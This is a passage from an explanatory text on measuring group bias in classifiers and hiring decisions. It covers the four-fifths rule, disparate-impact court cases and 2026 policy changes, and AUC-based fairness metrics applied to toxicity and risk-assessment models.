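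The best-known rule about the size of a gap comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) and other agencies adopted. Officials divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. They generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact (the guidelines' term for disparate impact), and generally don't treat a higher ratio that way. An employer that hires 20% of white applicants and 14% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.7, which is below the threshold.

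The rule depends only on the ratio, while a significance test depends heavily on the number of applicants, so the two can disagree in either direction. The two invented employers below illustrate this.

| | Hired from group 1 | Hired from group 2 | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,700 of 10,000 (47%) | 0.94 | Passes | 4.2 | Yes |
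| Small employer | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | Fails | 0.96 | No |

The large employer's gap is almost certainly not due to chance, and the employer would have hired another 300 people from the second group if the rates had been equal. The small employer's gap could easily be due to chance. One more hire from the second group would have raised its ratio to exactly 0.8, which is enough to pass. If two groups of 20 apply and every applicant has the same 50% chance of being hired, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, also found in simulations that the rule often indicated adverse impact where the groups did not really differ.

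Under the guidelines, a gap that passes the rule may still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A gap that fails the rule may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. The guidelines don't define "practical", so it's unclear whether the large employer's 3 points are enough.

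### Standard deviations in court

Courts had meanwhile begun to measure gaps by how unlikely they were to arise by chance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court considered grand jury selection in a Texas county that was 79% Mexican American. Over eleven years, officials had called 870 people for grand jury service, of whom 339 were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688. The shortfall was about 29 standard deviations, a figure that is essentially z. The Court said in a footnote that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

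*Hazelwood School District v. United States*, from the same year, applied this to hiring and showed how much the result depends on the comparison. A school district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. In the surrounding county, excluding the city, 5.7% of teachers were Black, which made the district's shortfall less than two standard deviations. Including the city raised the figure to 15.4% and the shortfall to more than six standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide which labour market was the right comparison, a question that a significance test cannot answer.

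Neither case settled whether a significant gap also has to be large. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of New England, faced that question in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The Boston police tested officers' hair for drugs every year. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white ones (0.3%). The plaintiffs denied using cocaine and argued that the test gave false positives on a type of hair common among Black people. The department's experts disputed that claim.

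The difference was 7.14 standard deviations. The department objected that the results were not independent because it had tested many of the same people year after year. Reusing one template sentence with many names creates the same problem. The department had barely developed the argument, and the court set it aside. The gap was significant on its own in at least three of the eight years.

The department's main defence was that the gap was too small to matter. Black officers passed 98.7% of their tests and white officers passed 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99. The trial judge agreed, using the four-fifths rule to measure practical significance.

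The appeals court reversed that decision, holding that plaintiffs can establish disparate impact with a statistically significant gap even if they can't show that it is practically significant. The court acknowledged good reasons to require a minimum size. The EEOC's guidelines seemed to expect one, a tiny gap is unlikely to conceal deliberate discrimination, and it is hard to be confident that a replacement would make a tiny gap smaller. But the court knew of no accepted way to measure practical significance, so judges would have to apply a "know-it-when-you-see-it standard", and employers and employees couldn't predict the result.

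Other judges have taken size into account. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), another federal appeals court found no disparate impact in a gap that was statistically significant but "of limited magnitude". In *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, Stenger (2015) also argued for a practical significance requirement. The large employer in the table might therefore have to defend its hiring test in Boston but not elsewhere.

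### What happens after someone shows a gap

The Boston court did not need to be strict about the size of the gap because showing a gap does not by itself win the case. Under Title VII, the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiffs can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with a smaller impact on the group.

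The EEOC's guidelines treat a selection procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it (for example, by showing that high scorers do better at the job) or has met certain other conditions. Under the guidelines, if two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

According to the Boston court, the size of a gap should count at these later steps. The larger the gap, the easier it is for plaintiffs to prove that an alternative would reduce it, and if the gap is small, they need a lot of data to do so. The court also saw little reason to keep a practice that serves no real business need just because it harms few people.

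In 2016, the First Circuit took up those later steps when it returned to the hair test in *Jones v. City of Boston*. NT Lakis' *Hair Testing Ruling by First Circuit Illustrates Challenge of Defending Selection Practice* reports that the judges found the test "indisputably" job-related and consistent with business necessity. They left it to a jury to decide whether the department should have adopted the plaintiffs' alternative, in which random urine tests would follow a positive hair test to catch false positives. The courts had by then found a gap of more than seven standard deviations and a sound reason for the test, but had not established whether the department had broken the law.

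An auditor can ask similar questions about a classifier. If the newspaper's filter removed Barton's comments at a higher rate, the auditor would ask whether the filter really finds toxic comments, and then whether another filter would find as many while removing fewer of Barton's harmless ones.

### Arguments over a fixed ratio

Critics of the four-fifths rule call its 0.8 cutoff arbitrary. The Boston court had more specific objections, which it illustrated with an imaginary police force of 500 Black and 1,200 white officers. Suppose a new policy leads the force to fire 90 Black officers and no white ones. If "selection" means keeping one's job, the rates are 82% and 100%, and the policy passes the rule. Now suppose the force gives raises to 3 Black officers (0.6%) and 12 white officers (1%). The raises fail, although they affect far fewer people and matter less than losing a job.

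Redefining selection as being fired would catch the first policy, but then the rule would also condemn a force that fired one Black officer and nobody else. The real hair test has the same ambiguity. The ratio of clean results is 0.99, a comfortable pass, but if one divides the lower rate of positive results by the higher, the ratio is 0.21. Most classifiers that look for something bad raise this problem, because the operator can count either the people it flags or the people it leaves alone. (The UK's benefits department has also borrowed the four-fifths rule, for a model that looks for fraud.)

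The rule can also be misleading because it doesn't account for whether the decisions were right. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Of the experienced workers who apply, 33% would repay on time, compared with 10% of the young ones. The table shows two of the paper's classifiers, with the ratio added.

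| | Good applicants selected (experienced / young) | Bad applicants selected (experienced / young) | All applicants selected (experienced / young) | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% | 0.78 | Fails |
| Equal selection rates | 45% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 35% / 35% | 1.00 | Passes |

The first classifier treats the two groups alike, both among applicants who would repay and among those who wouldn't, yet it fails the comparison of selection rates. The second selects both groups at the same rate but rejects 55% of the experienced workers who would have repaid and only 20% of the young workers who would have. Bargh and colleagues acknowledge that legal checks often compare selection rates because nobody may know which of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

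Defenders of the four-fifths rule can fairly reply that much of this criticism concerns a use the EEOC rejected in 1979, when it explained that the rule was not a legal definition and should not control every case. The Boston court thought the rule could help agencies decide where to look, and help employers who don't want to pay for a full statistical study. A known number also gives people something to plan around, which "large enough to matter" does not. If statistical significance alone replaced the rule, an employer with enough applicants would have to justify practically every gap.

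This reply works for a rule that decides which gaps to examine first, but much less well when an employer offers a ratio above 0.8 as proof that there is no problem, as Boston did. ETS also uses fixed cut-offs, but a reviewer can keep a category C question if there is a good reason for the difference. ETS also measures the difference between comparable people, which the four-fifths rule does not do.

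Even with a better number, testers and courts would still need judgement, because practical significance depends on what happens to people as well as how many it happens to. The Boston court used the example of two drugs. A slightly higher rate of mild side effects may not make one of them unsafe, but the same increase in deaths could be reason enough to withdraw it. Likewise, a gap in one part of a promotion exam matters less than the same gap in a test that labels police officers as drug users and gets them fired.

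### The law in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, but Congress has not repealed it. Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) traces the change to April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies not to enforce rules against unintended discriminatory effects. The Transportation Department dropped its rule in June 2026. National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability* describes a similar change to the rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money.

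On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) reports the objection that the EEOC allowed employment liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. The Justice Department added that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that a group of former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers.

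The EEOC now gives priority to intentional discrimination, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how adverse-impact rules could apply to hiring software, but the agency took it off its website in early 2025. Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported that the agency voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records. The agency may also rescind the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it has sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review.

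None of this changes Title VII. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases. If the guidelines were withdrawn, employers would lose the protection they now get from validating their tests but could still be sued. Ogletree Deakins notes elsewhere that data can also serve as indirect evidence of intentional discrimination, so group statistics will keep appearing in court for that reason too.

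Some states and cities have their own rules for automated decisions. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, whatever the employer intended. California's civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish each group's selection rate and its ratio to the highest group's rate, but sets no minimum ratio.

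The European Union's AI Act doesn't set a ratio either. It requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, to examine their data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps against those biases. A gap with no such consequence falls outside that duty, even if it is statistically significant. These provisions were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

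## When does a score shift put examples in the wrong order?

The four-fifths rule compares the outcomes of decisions, such as hiring an applicant or removing a comment, but many classifiers aren't tied to a single decision. One website might remove comments that a toxicity model scores above 0.5, another might remove only those above 0.9, and a third might use the scores only to sort its moderators' queue. An error rate measured at one threshold may be a poor estimate of the error rate at another.

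Borkan and colleagues therefore measured bias directly from the scores, using five metrics that need no threshold. Their central distinction is between score shifts that put harmless and toxic comments in the wrong order and those that don't.

### Five ways of counting pairs

Each metric compares a subgroup, such as comments that mention Muslims, with the "background", which is the rest of the data. Splitting both by true label gives four sets of comments. A metric measures how often a comment from one set scores higher than a comment from another, across all possible pairs.

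Here is a new version of the newspaper's filter, with Barton as the subgroup and Ashby as the background.

| True label | Ashby | Barton (subgroup) |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 |
| Toxic | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.62, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 |

Each set has four comments, so every metric uses 16 pairs. P is the share of pairs for which the statement in brackets is true.

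| Metric | Formula | For Barton | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(subgroup toxic > subgroup harmless) | 16/16 | 1.00 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | P(background toxic > subgroup harmless) | 15/16 | 0.94 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | P(subgroup toxic > background harmless) | 16/16 | 1.00 |
| Positive AEG | ½ − P(background toxic > subgroup toxic) | ½ − 6/16 | +0.13 |
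| Negative AEG | ½ − P(background harmless > subgroup harmless) | ½ − 3/16 | +0.31 |

The three AUCs should be as close to 1 as possible. Here the Subgroup AUC is 1 because the filter scores every toxic Barton comment above every harmless one. The BPSN AUC is lower because of one pair, in which a harmless Barton comment at 0.60 outscores a toxic Ashby comment at 0.55. A threshold of 0.50 would sort Ashby's comments perfectly and 0.61 would do the same for Barton's, but no single threshold works for both towns. A low BPSN AUC suggests false positives in the subgroup, and a low BNSP AUC suggests false negatives there.

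The Average Equality Gap (AEG) compares the scores of toxic subgroup comments with those of toxic background comments, or harmless with harmless. Ideally, each side outscores the other half the time, which gives an AEG of 0. At the extremes, +0.5 means that every subgroup comment outscores every comparable background comment, and −0.5 means the reverse.

All five metrics are versions of the Mann-Whitney statistic. If U(A, B) is the number of pairs in which a member of B outscores a member of A, with ties counting as half, then

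AUC = U(negatives, positives) / (number of negatives × number of positives)

Positive AEG = ½ − U(subgroup positives, background positives) / (number of subgroup positives × number of background positives)

Statisticians use the same U to test whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. With 10,000 harmless comments on each side, a negative AEG of just 0.01 would be statistically significant.

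Borkan and colleagues also define the positive AEG as an integral. For each threshold, let x be the subgroup's true positive rate and y the background's. Plot the two against each other for every threshold, and the AEG is the area between that curve and the diagonal:

∫₀¹ (y − x) dx

The paper presents the definitions as equivalent, but the integral has the opposite sign. If the subgroup's toxic comments score higher, more of them pass each threshold, so x exceeds y and the integral is negative. For Barton, the integral is 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125, while counting pairs gives +0.125. (The negative AEG's definitions agree in sign because its integral uses true negative rates, which fall as scores rise.) The paper's tables and all the AEGs below use the version that counts pairs, in which a positive value means that the subgroup scores higher.

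The paper's claim that an AEG of 0 means identical averages is also wrong. If the background's toxic comments score 0.6 and 0.7 and the subgroup's score 0.5 and 0.95, each group has the higher score in two of the four cross-group pairs, so the AEG is 0. But the background's average is 0.65 and the subgroup's is 0.725.

### Seven simulated classifiers

To show how the metrics behave, Borkan and colleagues simulated seven subgroups whose scores differ from the background in different ways.

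| Case | Subgroup's scores compared with the background's | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | As in B, with more toxic examples in the subgroup | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
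| E | Toxic and harmless examples poorly separated | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| F | More spread out, without overlap between toxic and harmless | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| G | More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

Cases A and B are both score shifts. In about a quarter of B's BPSN pairs, the harmless subgroup example scores higher than the toxic background example, so any single threshold will make many mistakes. In A, the AUC of 0.99 means that only roughly one pair in a hundred is out of order, and one threshold sorts practically everything correctly. Yet the AEG is 0.42 in A and 0.5 in B, so an auditor who looked only at the AEGs would think the two classifiers almost equally bad.

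The AEG is so high in case A because it depends only on the order of the scores and ignores the distance between them. Suppose two sets of scores follow normal curves with the same standard deviation σ, and the subgroup's scores are higher by δ. Then

AEG = Φ(δ / (σ√2)) − ½

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. Take a shift of 0.04. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the AEG is about 0.06. If they are bunched together with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same shift gives 0.42, as in case A. In the extreme, harmless background comments might all score between 0.01 and 0.03 and harmless subgroup comments between 0.04 and 0.06. The AEG is then 0.5, the maximum, although no sensible threshold for removal would be anywhere near these scores. Good classifiers tend to give most harmless comments very low scores, so this isn't a far-fetched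 situation.

In case E, the filter scores the subgroup's toxic examples too low and its harmless ones too high, which moves both towards the middle. The two AEGs therefore have opposite signs, which distinguishes poor separation from a shift.

The metrics don't flag Case F. The subgroup's scores vary much more than the background's, but they lie above the background's as often as below, so the differences cancel out in the AEG. Every toxic example still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUCs are perfect. The wider spread could be a problem if an operator acts only on extreme scores. Borkan and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether it is, and advise more sensitive metrics if so.

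They derive a rule of thumb from these cases. Variation in the AUCs across groups "likely indicates a problematic bias", because it confirms that examples are in the wrong order. Variation in the AEGs may indicate one. Developers should judge subtle differences like those in A and F case by case, and some bias may not show up in any of the five metrics.

### The toxicity results of 2019

Borkan and colleagues applied the metrics to two versions of the toxicity model behind Perspective API, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service for websites. The original, TOXICITY@1, was known for giving high scores to harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". People often use these words in abuse, so the model had learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. For TOXICITY@6, Jigsaw added harmless training examples that contained these words.

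One test used 77,000 synthetic sentences, which Jigsaw made by inserting 50 identity terms into templates. Half the sentences were clearly toxic and half were clearly harmless, regardless of the identity term.

| Term | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@1 | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@6 | Negative AEG, TOXICITY@1 | Negative AEG, TOXICITY@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
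| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The 0.43 means that, more often than not, TOXICITY@1 scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence from the rest of the data. The Subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98, so the model could separate toxic from harmless sentences when all of them contained the word, but it had shifted all their scores upwards.

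TOXICITY@6 fixed most of the mis-ordering but hardly changed the negative AEGs, which rose for "bisexual" and "queer". A harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than another harmless sentence in about 97% of pairs, but it outscored fewer toxic sentences than before. That is a large improvement for a website that removes comments scoring above a well-chosen threshold, though the retraining would look like a failure if judged by the AEG alone.

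The synthetic test is narrow, and its sentences are far from independent because they share templates. The other test used the 1.8 million real comments. For 450,000 of them, crowd workers had labelled the identities mentioned, choosing from a list. The workers caught phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity words would miss. Jigsaw used earlier labels to train models that preselected some of the comments, so that the workers would see identities often enough.

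Both models did worse on the real comments, and their results varied more between groups, although mostly the same groups had the poorest results. Comments mentioning Black, Jewish or gay people were among those the models handled worst, and comments mentioning men or Christians were among the least affected. The retraining helped with comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most examples, but made much less difference across comments of all lengths. It did not help with short comments mentioning Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

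On the real comments that Borkan and colleagues tested, the negative AEGs were mostly above zero and the positive AEGs mostly below zero. Harmless comments about identity therefore tended to score too high and toxic ones somewhat too low, as in case E. The paper describes the overall pattern as a skew towards toxicity, but a uniform shift in that direction would have put both kinds of AEG above zero. This matters for repairing such a model because a separate threshold can compensate for a uniform shift but can't separate toxic and harmless comments whose scores overlap.

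### Why five numbers instead of one

The same Jigsaw researchers had earlier used a single metric, pinned AUC, which is the AUC calculated on a mixture of equal-sized samples from the subgroup and the whole dataset. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues explain why they stopped using it.

Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs: one within the background, one within the subgroup, and two that compare across them. Each AUC is weighted by its share of the pairs, so the weights change with the proportion of toxic comments in the subgroup. When the team deleted half the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the synthetic test, the pinned AUC of TOXICITY@1 for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The same model looked less biased because the test contained fewer of the sentences it handled badly.

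Averaging also hides the problem when the data are perfectly balanced, because each of the four AUCs then has a weight of about a quarter. For "gay", the pinned AUC was 0.87 even though the BPSN AUC was 0.57, because the other three were close to 1.

### A good threshold exists, but nobody uses it

The rule of thumb treats case A leniently because one threshold could work for both groups, but the operator may be using a different threshold. Suppose harmless comments from Ashby score between 0.2 and 0.4, harmless comments from Barton score between 0.35 and 0.55, and toxic comments from either town score above 0.6. All three AUCs are 1.0, and a threshold of 0.58 would produce no mistakes. But the newspaper removes everything that scores above 0.5, so it deletes some harmless comments from Barton and none from Ashby.

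Only the AEGs vary here, so under the rule there may be a problem, and in this case there clearly is one. The newspaper can fix it quickly by moving the threshold, but someone has to find it first by checking the error rates at the current threshold. If no comment crosses a threshold, whether the shift harms anyone depends on what else the operator does with the scores.

### Thresholds that don't matter

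An AUC gives every mis-ordered pair the same weight. If a website removes only comments that score above 0.95, a harmless comment at 0.31 outscoring a toxic one at 0.30 has no effect on what is removed. A large gap in BPSN AUC could consist entirely of such pairs. Groups with equal AUCs can also have very different error rates at the threshold the website uses.

*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) constructs an example of the second problem. A bank lends to applicants who score above a threshold, and a high score means an applicant is likely to repay. Reliable borrowers from both groups have the same chance of outscoring an unreliable one, so the BNSP AUCs are equal. At a threshold of 0.85, however, the bank turns away 30% of the reliable borrowers in one group and 60% in the other. These rates match only at a threshold of 0.72, where the bank would also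 lend to about a quarter of the unreliable applicants, probably more than it could afford. Equal BNSP AUCs guarantee only that the rates match at some threshold, which may not be one the bank can use.

The same thing happened, more mildly, when Vogel and colleagues trained a model on COMPAS data and required equal BPSN AUCs for Black defendants and everyone else. The AUCs became nearly equal. But in the top quarter of scores, where a court would be likely to set a threshold for denying bail, the model still made slightly more ranking errors against Black people who did not reoffend. The researchers recommend matching the groups' score distributions over the range of thresholds the operator might use, which reduced overall accuracy only slightly on these data.

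The US government has relied on equal AUCs too. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) discusses PATTERN, a tool the Justice Department uses to estimate whether people leaving federal prison will be rearrested or returned to custody. A prisoner's risk category affects access to some resources and the chance to earn credits towards early release. In a 2020 report, the department called PATTERN racially neutral because its AUCs for different racial groups were nearly equal. The department has changed the thresholds between risk categories several times, once partly to reduce racial disparities. Moving a threshold can't change an AUC, so by the department's reasoning these changes had no effect on PATTERN's racial neutrality.

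Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also show that the classifier with the higher AUC can make more mistakes. In one of their examples, a classifier with an AUC of 0.84 gets six out of ten cases right at the usual threshold, while another with an AUC of 0.64 gets eight right. AUC also doesn't measure how likely a positive result is to be correct. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), an AUC of about 0.70 corresponds to a precision of around 70% if half the people assessed are truly positive, 25% if a tenth are, and 10% if 3% are.

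Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, replied that most of these objections apply to any metric used on its own. They point out that accuracy, which Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use for comparison, has well-known faults, such as weighting false positives and false negatives equally. They also argue for looking beyond a single threshold because operators change their thresholds, populations change, and many people use scores as advice. If only some thresholds are realistic, an auditor can calculate a partial AUC over that range.

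The reply is convincing about choosing between models. The two sides disagree less about group bias than their titles suggest, because Baker and colleagues accept that a good AUC does little to rule out poor performance for one group. Neither paper supports the Justice Department's inference that equal AUCs show neutrality.

Another response is to measure the area between two groups' ROC curves, called ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area). A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. If one group's curve is higher in some places and lower in others, the two AUCs can be equal even though the curves differ. ABROCA adds up the absolute differences between the curves, so they don't cancel out.

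ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, also includes random differences between the curves. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups with identical true curves, so the correct value was always 0. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. Lum and colleagues found the same distortion in the variance of group error rates. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) found that ABROCA follows no standard distribution, and proposed a randomisation test, which compares the observed value with those that arise by chance.

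### A better BPSN AUC with worse errors

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained new models on 160,000 of Jigsaw's real comments and found the same pattern. An ordinary model had an overall AUC of 0.94, but its BPSN AUC was 0.76 for comments mentioning Black people and 0.78 for those mentioning white people. Its BNSP AUCs were about 0.95 or higher for the groups with enough toxic comments to measure.

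Surana then trained a second model that gave more weight to comments from rare groups. By the BPSN AUC, it was a clear success.

| Comments mentioning | BPSN AUC, ordinary | BPSN AUC, reweighted | Excess error rate, ordinary | Excess error rate, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.78 | 0.88 | 19.9 points | 21.7 points |
| Black people | 0.76 | 0.82 | 16.7 points | 22.8 points |
| Muslims | 0.82 | 0.91 | 9.3 points | 6.9 points |
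| Gay people | 0.80 | 0.92 | 16.5 points | 12.6 points |

At a threshold of 0.5, a group's excess error rate is the model's error rate on comments that mention the group minus its error rate on comments that mention no identity. This rose for two of these four groups while their BPSN AUC improved. The BPSN AUC covers only one kind of mis-ordering, and the BNSP AUC fell for every group where Surana could measure it.

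The reweighted model also made a few extreme mistakes. It lowered the average score of harmless comments mentioning white people from 0.21 to 0.13, but scored 3.8% of them above 0.99, along with 4.3% of harmless comments mentioning gay people. The ordinary model scored none of these comments that high. A website that automatically removes only comments scoring above 0.99 would have deleted harmless comments under the reweighted model but not under the ordinary one. Judging by the percentages, the samples contained fewer than 200 and 100 comments respectively, so only about seven and four comments scored this high. That is too few to estimate how often such mistakes happen, but enough to show that they can happen while the BPSN AUC rises.

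### When the labels are wrong

All five metrics depend on the crowd workers' labels being correct. Suppose the workers consistently mistook affectionate insults between friends for abuse, mostly in comments about one group. If a filter learned the same mistake, it would rank the comments as the workers did, and its AUCs would be excellent. A filter that correctly gave these comments low scores would appear to miss toxic comments about that group, and its BNSP AUC would fall.

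Borkan and colleagues tried to limit this problem by asking several people to label each comment. That removes random disagreement but not a prejudice or misunderstanding that most of them share. Pfohl and colleagues point out that when measurement is biased, nobody can detect the resulting errors from the data without knowing how the bias works. The synthetic sentences are stronger evidence in this respect, because Jigsaw wrote them to be obviously toxic or obviously harmless.

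### Accurate scores in the wrong order

A classifier can rank people equally well within each group and still seriously mis-order people from different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a model on COMPAS data to distinguish people who reoffended violently within two years from people who did not reoffend. Its AUC was 0.74 among Black people and 0.70 among white people, so if anything it appeared to work slightly better for Black people. The company behind COMPAS had defended its tool by citing similar AUCs within each race.

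Kallus and Zhou then compared people across the two groups, using a metric they call xAUC:

xAUC(a, b) = P(a positive from group a outscores a negative from group b)

The model put a Black reoffender and a white non-reoffender in the right order 81% of the time. For a white reoffender and a Black non-reoffender, the rate was only 60%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. These rates are called xAUCs. With just two groups, they are the same as the BNSP and BPSN AUCs, with Black people as the subgroup. Researchers still use the metric. *FairPOT* (2025), for example, counts a model as fair if its two xAUCs differ by no more than a stated tolerance.

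By the rule of thumb, a 21-point gap would very likely be problematic bias. But the model's scores were well calibrated within each race, and a calibrated filter for the newspaper can produce the same pattern. Suppose the filter gives every comment a score of either 0.2 or 0.8, and these scores are exactly right in both towns.

| Score | Ashby comments | Of which toxic | Barton comments | Of which toxic |
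|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |

Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.72 within each town. With Barton as the subgroup, the BNSP AUC is 0.94 and the BPSN AUC is 0.50. The filter does no better than chance at ranking toxic comments from Ashby above harmless ones from Barton, even though comments with the same score are equally likely to be toxic in both towns. The BNSP and BPSN AUCs differ because more of Barton's comments resemble toxic ones, including many that are harmless.

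Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that, when base rates differ, calling such a disparity wrong assumes that innocent people from each group ought to face the same risk of being ranked too high. People can reasonably hold that view, but the xAUC can't establish it. Pfohl and colleagues analysed several simple ways in which groups can differ and found that even the best possible model usually gives the groups different scores among examples with the same true label. The exception is when the model doesn't use group membership and the groups differ only in their base rates, so that toxic comments look alike in both groups and so do harmless ones.

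An auditor who finds a low BPSN AUC therefore still has to work out why the harmless comments score so high. The cause was clear for TOXICITY@1 because the synthetic sentences with "gay" used the same templates as the rest and differed only in that word. Real comments from two towns, or real defendants of two races, differ in many ways at once, so the cause is harder to identify.

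## Can a fair classifier have different error rates for different groups?

A calibrated classifier can rank people from different groups in the wrong order and make different kinds of mistakes about each group. When the groups' base rates differ, the classifier's error rates almost always have to differ too, so an auditor with enough data will find a statistically significant gap in at least one of them, however careful the developers were.

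### A lender with a calibrated score

Suppose a lender scores applicants for the risk that they won't repay, and refuses everyone who scores above 0.5. A false positive is an applicant who would have repaid but is refused. The classifier gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.8. There are two groups of 1,000 applicants, and in each group exactly 20% of those who score 0.2 would default, as would 80% of those who score 0.8. Half of group A score 0.8, but only a fifth of group B do.

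| Score | Group A: would default | Group A: would repay | Group B: would default | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (refused) | 400 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.2 (accepted) | 100 | 400 | 160 | 640 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 320 | 680 |

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| All mistakes | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
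| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (5.9%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

The lender uses the same threshold for everyone, its refusals are correct equally often in both groups, and it makes the same number of mistakes about each. But it refuses one in five reliable borrowers from group A and one in seventeen from group B, a highly significant difference (z ≈ 7.4).

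The gap arises because a fifth of high-scoring applicants in each group would repay. Group A has more high scorers, so it has more reliable borrowers with high scores. It also has fewer reliable borrowers overall, so those with high scores make up a larger share of them.

### Why the rates can't all match

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equation that links the base rate (p), precision (PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). It can be derived in three steps.

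1. In a group of N people, pN are positive. The classifier catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives.
2. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. At a precision of 80%, for example, that is one wrong refusal for every four right ones.
3. Multiply the two to get the number of false positives, then divide by the (1 − p)N people who are truly negative.

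FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

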